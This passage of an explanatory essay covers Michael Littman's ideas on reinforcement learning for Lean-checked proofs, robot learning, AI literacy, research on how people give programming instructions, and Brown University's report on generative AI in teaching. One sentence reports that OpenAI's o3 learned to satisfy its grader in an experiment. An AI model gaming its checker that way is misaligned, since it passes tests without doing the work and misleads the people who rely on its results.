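where $b$ is the average reward so far. The last term is the direction in which to move the connections so that this particular proof becomes more likely. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so that $b$ is 0.001. A failure then has a weight of −0.001 and pushes the network very slightly away from what it just did. A success has a weight of 0.999 and pushes it strongly towards the proof that worked. This is how the loop can turn a minuscule chance of a good idea into a reasonable one.

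The loop teaches a model to pass its checker, much as OpenAI's o3 learned to satisfy its grader in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. This does little harm in mathematics, because Lean accepts only valid proofs, provided people have stated the theorem correctly and Lean has no bug.

Checking has also become much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to rewrite it in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. The estimate depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook, and it compares hours of human labor with what are presumably hours on the clock. Even if the estimate is ten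 times too high, people would still have needed about 13,000 hours.

None of this proves that Littman's loop produced the Riemann proof. Lean checked the finished proof, but that doesn't show how much similar checking went into Claude's training. Still, Yudkowsky drew nearly the same lesson from the proof as Littman, that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

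Littman told Scallan that neural networks had not made the old problems of reinforcement learning better understood, just "more solved in a practical sense". That could also describe the Riemann proof, since a proof can pass every test and still explain little. The proof came without an ordinary mathematical paper, and its written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Gómez-Serrano had told Brown University in August that he didn't think "a proof that nobody understands is helpful".

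Littman's favorite use of chatbots is also one where he can easily check the answer. He told Ocean State Media, in *A chat with Brown University's new AI administrator*, that he describes a word on the tip of his tongue and the chatbot suggests what it might be. He can't recall the word himself, but he recognizes it as soon as he sees it. He very rarely accepts AI suggestions for finishing his sentences, and if one differs at all from what he was going to write, he uses his own version.

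Housework is much harder for AI to learn. Littman told Scallan that AI was "very far behind" on a robot that could find its way around someone's house. Researchers were filling warehouses with robots to collect more experience, but he thought this was too slow and that there were too many special cases.

To illustrate the first difficulty with invented numbers, suppose again that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A data center that runs 10,000 one-minute proof attempts at a time gets about ten successes a minute. A warehouse with 100 robots, each taking ten minutes to load a dishwasher, makes 600 attempts an hour and averages one success every hour and forty minutes. Failed attempts can also break plates, which someone has to clean up. The second difficulty is worse, because the next kitchen has a different dishwasher and perhaps new obstacles, such as a pet.

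Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the robotics company Physical Intelligence are more hopeful about scale. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue that larger models and more varied data will do for robots what they did for language. They agree with Littman that robots must learn from real experience, but disagree about whether the special cases will run out. They think one general model can apply what it learns from one task or robot body to another.

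Littman had heard others make a similar argument, and told Scallan there was some evidence for it. But he thought no number of examples could cover all the decisions an animal has to make to survive, so there had to be "something else". If Hausman and Springenberg are right, a robot will still need real attempts in each new kitchen, but perhaps far fewer, because it won't have to start from nothing.

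## Why the public should understand AI and how it could learn

AI's abilities keep changing, and Littman thinks the public needs help to keep up. He told Digital Disruption in 2025 that earlier waves of excitement about AI had died down because the technology couldn't handle the messiness of the real world. He said that this time the technology could handle it, but the real world "wasn't quite ready" for it.

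Littman said the challenge was to make people "appropriately wary". People who are too afraid to try AI will miss tools that could help them work faster and more accurately, while people who use it carelessly may come to harm. He didn't say how wary people should be, and the right amount depends on what they are asking. Asking a chatbot for a forgotten word carries almost no risk, but asking it for the right dose of a medicine carries a lot. To tell these cases apart, people have to know something about where chatbots fail.

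His other reason is about control. In AIhub's *Code to Joy* (2023), an interview about his book of the same name, he said people must be willing to learn to express what they want in a way a machine can carry out. If they don't, companies will often "step in and do it for us", and the machines will serve somebody else's interest. He thought people had already lost some autonomy this way.

Littman pointed out to Ocean State Media that chatbots have made it much easier to tell a machine what to do, because people no longer need a technical background. Clear instructions make a machine less likely to misunderstand its user, but they can't stop the company that built it from designing it to suit itself. A traveler might describe the perfect hotel very clearly and still not know whether the chatbot favors hotels that pay its maker a commission.

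### Three levels and a network

At the National Science Foundation, Littman and his colleagues divided people into three groups by how much they need to know about AI. People who build AI must understand it at the "nuts and bolts level", or the technology will stop maturing. Doctors, biologists and others who apply it to difficult technical problems must know its strengths and limits. Everyone else needs some understanding of what is going on, because so much of society now runs on software. Children need a foundation in AI before anyone knows which group they will join.

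Littman said least about what everyone else should know, although his case for public understanding depends on it. His own explanations of chatbots would be a good start, especially the difference between what a model retains from training and what it picks up in a conversation. The groups also overlap, since a doctor who knows when to distrust an AI system that reads X-rays may be no better than anyone else at judging a chatbot's tax advice.

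Much of this learning would have to happen outside school, through what the foundation calls informal education. In 2025 Littman saw plenty of news stories about AI but no children's shows teaching the basics, as such shows have done for other sciences. His own efforts include jokes and songs. Amii mentions an a cappella song about overfitting, set to the tune of Michael Jackson's "Thriller". Overfitting happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

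Littman thinks people will need to keep learning about AI. He proposed a "two way knowledge distribution network", modeled on software updates. Developers used to ship a program and move on, but now users report bugs and developers send out corrections. In his network, new knowledge about AI would go out to all three groups, and reports of what wasn't working would come back to the people who build it. Trained intermediaries would sit between the groups. They would know AI well enough to help the people putting it into practice, without developing it themselves, and he thought this could become a new profession.

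Littman didn't work through an example, so this one is not his. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported in November 2026 on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots, in which 14% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Suppose a voter asks for the registration deadline, gets the date from the previous election and notices the mistake.

The voter tells the county election office. An intermediary there suspects that the chatbot relied on its training instead of looking up the current date, and reports the question and the wrong answer to the developer. The intermediary also alerts other counties, which tell voters to check dates on the official website. The developer makes the chatbot check that website before it answers, and the same intermediaries spread news of the change.

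A voter who doesn't notice the mistake can't report it, and one who notices after the deadline has already lost out. The intermediary may also have to settle disputes over test results. When the nonprofit found that about one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved the election answers of its chatbot, Copilot. Reports of failure can therefore already reach developers through testers and journalists, but Littman complains that such channels are too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

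When the podcast's host asked whether government, universities or technology companies would run the network, Littman said he didn't know. He had been trying the idea out on people, hoping somebody would see a way to do it. He also left open who would pay for it and who would train the intermediaries. AI companies have the money and can fix the faults, but they would then be in charge of publicizing their own products' failures. The US government has helped pay for a similar public network in farming since 1914. Its extension agents bring university research to farmers and take farmers' problems back to the universities, though farming changes much more slowly than chatbots do.

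Another weakness of the comparison with software is that knowledge can't be installed automatically, as an update can. Littman accepts that people need time to absorb a new idea, but he thinks the bigger delay for now is in how organizations pass knowledge on, and that they could do it considerably faster.

### Learning to give instructions

*Code to Joy: Why Everyone Should Learn a Little Programming* is for readers who are not computer scientists. Littman argues that they already know more about programming than they think. Each chapter shows where one component of programs turns up in ordinary life and ends with a way for a machine to learn it from data. The chapter on conditionals, or "if-then" statements, uses the example of a wedding, where anyone who has something to say must speak now or stay silent forever. While researching another chapter, Littman found a passage in a Jewish prayer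 book with 14 conditions to check before deciding whether to read it.

He also had a dishwasher that was acting up, and when he read the manual, he noticed that it kept mixing rules with examples, such as a rule for what goes in the top rack followed by a list of items that fit. He told AIhub that people instruct each other this way all the time, but they didn't program computers this way. Traditional programming used only rules, and machine learning used only examples. He thought combining them would give people the best chance of being understood accurately. This is now much easier to test, because anyone can put a rule and an example in the same message to a chatbot.

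By 2025 Littman was saying that programming stays hard even without the parentheses and commas, because people still have to work out what they want and explain it. He told Digital Disruption that his research was finding that people trained in programming do this better in plain English, even when instructing another person. He was almost certainly referring to *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025), since he co-authored it.

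They recruited 242 people online and put them in pairs. One person, the sender, read a task wrapped in a long story and rewrote it in simpler, more general words. For example, the task of finding the largest number in a list was presented as a story about someone choosing an apartment by how many days late they could pay the rent. The other person, the receiver, saw only the rewritten version. Both then answered four test questions, two of them about unusual cases. Over four such tasks, senders answered 66% of the questions correctly and receivers 52%.

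The researchers also gave the senders' instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In a second study, 95 people wrote instructions directly for GPT-4 on more realistic tasks, such as calculating a bill with special offers. GPT-4 either answered the test questions itself or wrote a program to answer them. The table shows how many more questions out of four were answered correctly, on average, when the sender was a programmer. The figures are adjusted for age, education, the difficulty of the task and how well the sender understood it.

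| Who followed the instructions | Extra correct answers out of four |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 answering, first study | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4 writing a program, first study | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4 answering, second study | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 writing a program, second study | 0.29 |

Programmers also understood the tasks better. In the first study they got 0.45 more of the four questions right themselves, and each extra question a sender got right was worth about 0.31 of a question to the receiver. Adding this to the figure in the table gives a rough total for the programmers' advantage:

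$$0.43 + 0.31 \times 0.45 \approx 0.57$$

That is about 14 percentage points, a useful advantage but one that Pickering and colleagues call "not overwhelming". They didn't teach anyone to program, and people who are good at precise instructions may be more likely to take up programming. The results therefore don't show that Littman's readers would gain the same advantage from learning a little programming.

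The evidence on examples is better in one respect, because the researchers randomly chose who had to supply them. In the second study, examples made almost no difference when GPT-4 answered the questions itself. When it wrote a program, they added 0.42 correct answers out of four, more than the programmers' advantage in the same test. This partly supports the lesson of the dishwasher manual. But the examples have to be right, and half of the non-programmers' descriptions in that test included at least one wrong example.

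Many instructions failed simply because they left out necessary information. The researchers read 100 descriptions from the second study and judged that only 22 contained everything needed to answer the questions, while 36 contained none of it. Even with a complete description, GPT-4 answered an average of only 1.6 out of four questions correctly. Newer models would presumably do much better with complete descriptions, but even a very good model can only guess if a shopkeeper forgets to mention that members pay a different surcharge.

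### Does knowledge lead to sensible trust?

Littman's case for AI literacy assumes that people who know more about AI will be wary of the right things. It helps to define this more exactly. Suppose a person gets many answers from a chatbot and accepts some of them. A simple measure of how well that person discriminates is

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer is right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer is wrong})$$

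Someone who believes every answer has $D = 0$, and so does someone who believes none. A person who accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones has $D = 0.7$. On this reading, Littman wants education to raise $D$, which is different from making people trust AI more or less.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. People's views of how capable or ethical AI was did not explain this pattern. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities.

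This supports Littman's worry about blind trust, but it counts against his hope that education will get people to try AI. He likes to tell people that AI isn't magic, and if a sense of magic is part of what attracts them, he may talk some of them out of using it. That could still be a good result if, for instance, they stop asking a chatbot for medical advice that it often gets wrong. Willingness to use AI doesn't show whether people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, so it can't show whether education helps. A better test would be to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and compare their $D$ with everyone else's.

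### What the Brown committee found

Brown's provost, Francis Doyle, set up the committee in March 2025 to study how students and teachers were using generative AI. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) presents the conclusions of the committee's 13 faculty and staff members, not just Littman's opinions.

The committee collected 693 responses through an online form in October 2025. It warns that the sample is not representative, because anyone at Brown could respond and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to. Among respondents, 56% of undergraduates and 67% of graduate and medical students used generative AI daily or weekly. Common uses included explaining solutions to hard problems, revising written work and summarizing readings. Frequent use was more common in the life sciences (79%)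 than in the humanities and arts (41%).

Among the undergraduates, 88% were concerned that AI would reduce their learning and 87% feared that it would harm their ability to think. Daily users were less worried, but 78% were still concerned about long-term learning and 66% about their thinking. We can't tell from these figures whether the students are appropriately wary. Some may avoid using AI for the work they most need to practice, while others may worry and use it for that work anyway.

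Teachers had often given students little guidance. The committee examined almost 3,000 syllabi from the academic years 2023–24 and 2024–25, and more than half did not mention AI. Nick Burleson, an undergraduate, told The Brown Daily Herald, "Nobody has a clue of what to do and everybody has different opinions" (*University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks*, 2026). In an August 2026 interview with Brown University, Littman said that it is very hard to hold students to a standard that nobody has stated. By then an expanded committee had shared sample statements for teachers to adapt.

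The committee's use of AI illustrates what Littman's middle group needs to know. Master's students analyzed the syllabi with a local copy of the language model DeepSeek. Without this help, the committee would have read only 100 to 200 syllabi from each year. Another team had Google's Gemini summarize AI policies from 12 other universities, but Gemini did not distinguish official rules from advice from teaching centers. Committee members could correct this because they knew how universities work. They estimated that Gemini had saved them only a modest amount of time.

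On AI literacy, the Brown committee recommends new training for faculty and staff and, in the longer term, a label for courses that teach it. It says students need habits of ethical reasoning and of reflecting on how they learn, well beyond the ability to write a good prompt. A label would make these courses easier to find but wouldn't require anyone to take them, so the students who most need one could easily miss it. Brown's Open Curriculum leaves students largely free to choose what they study, and Doyle said in the August interview that this makes it hard to create checkpoints in their exposure to AI.

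Littman's own advice to students is blunter. In August 2025 he told Brown University that much was still unknown, but that one could argue that "mindless use of these tools produces mindlessness". He said students who let AI do all the work are harming themselves, as students who cheat always have. He was also reconsidering what teachers should ask for. A book the committee read suggests that if AI can produce B-minus work on almost any assignment, "maybe a B-minus is the new F", and students working with AI should have to do better.

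The warning conflicts somewhat with the higher standard, since a student who avoids AI may have to compete with classmates who use it. A year later, Littman said many students had told him they feared being forced to use a tool that might be harming their thinking. Advice to use AI carefully doesn't help students much if they feel they can't refuse to use it.

In the Cogut Institute for the Humanities' *I Think It's Bad for My Brain* (2026), Shelley Lee complains that discussions of AI at Brown and elsewhere rarely include students' own views, and that students come up mainly in worries about cheating. She doesn't mention the committee, and her criticism would be only partly fair to it, because more than 400 students filled in its form, though none of them was a member.

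Lee interviewed two juniors, Anika Kotapally and Chelsea Long, who joined a reading group on AI and science fiction in their first year. Both were deeply skeptical of AI, and neither has become an enthusiastic user. Long still has no ChatGPT account, although many of her friends study computer science and have to use AI for class. Littman usually presents understanding AI as a way to use it well, but these students wanted to understand it well enough to argue about it. Long's interest began with Alicia Yánez Cossío's 1975 short story "The IWM 1000".
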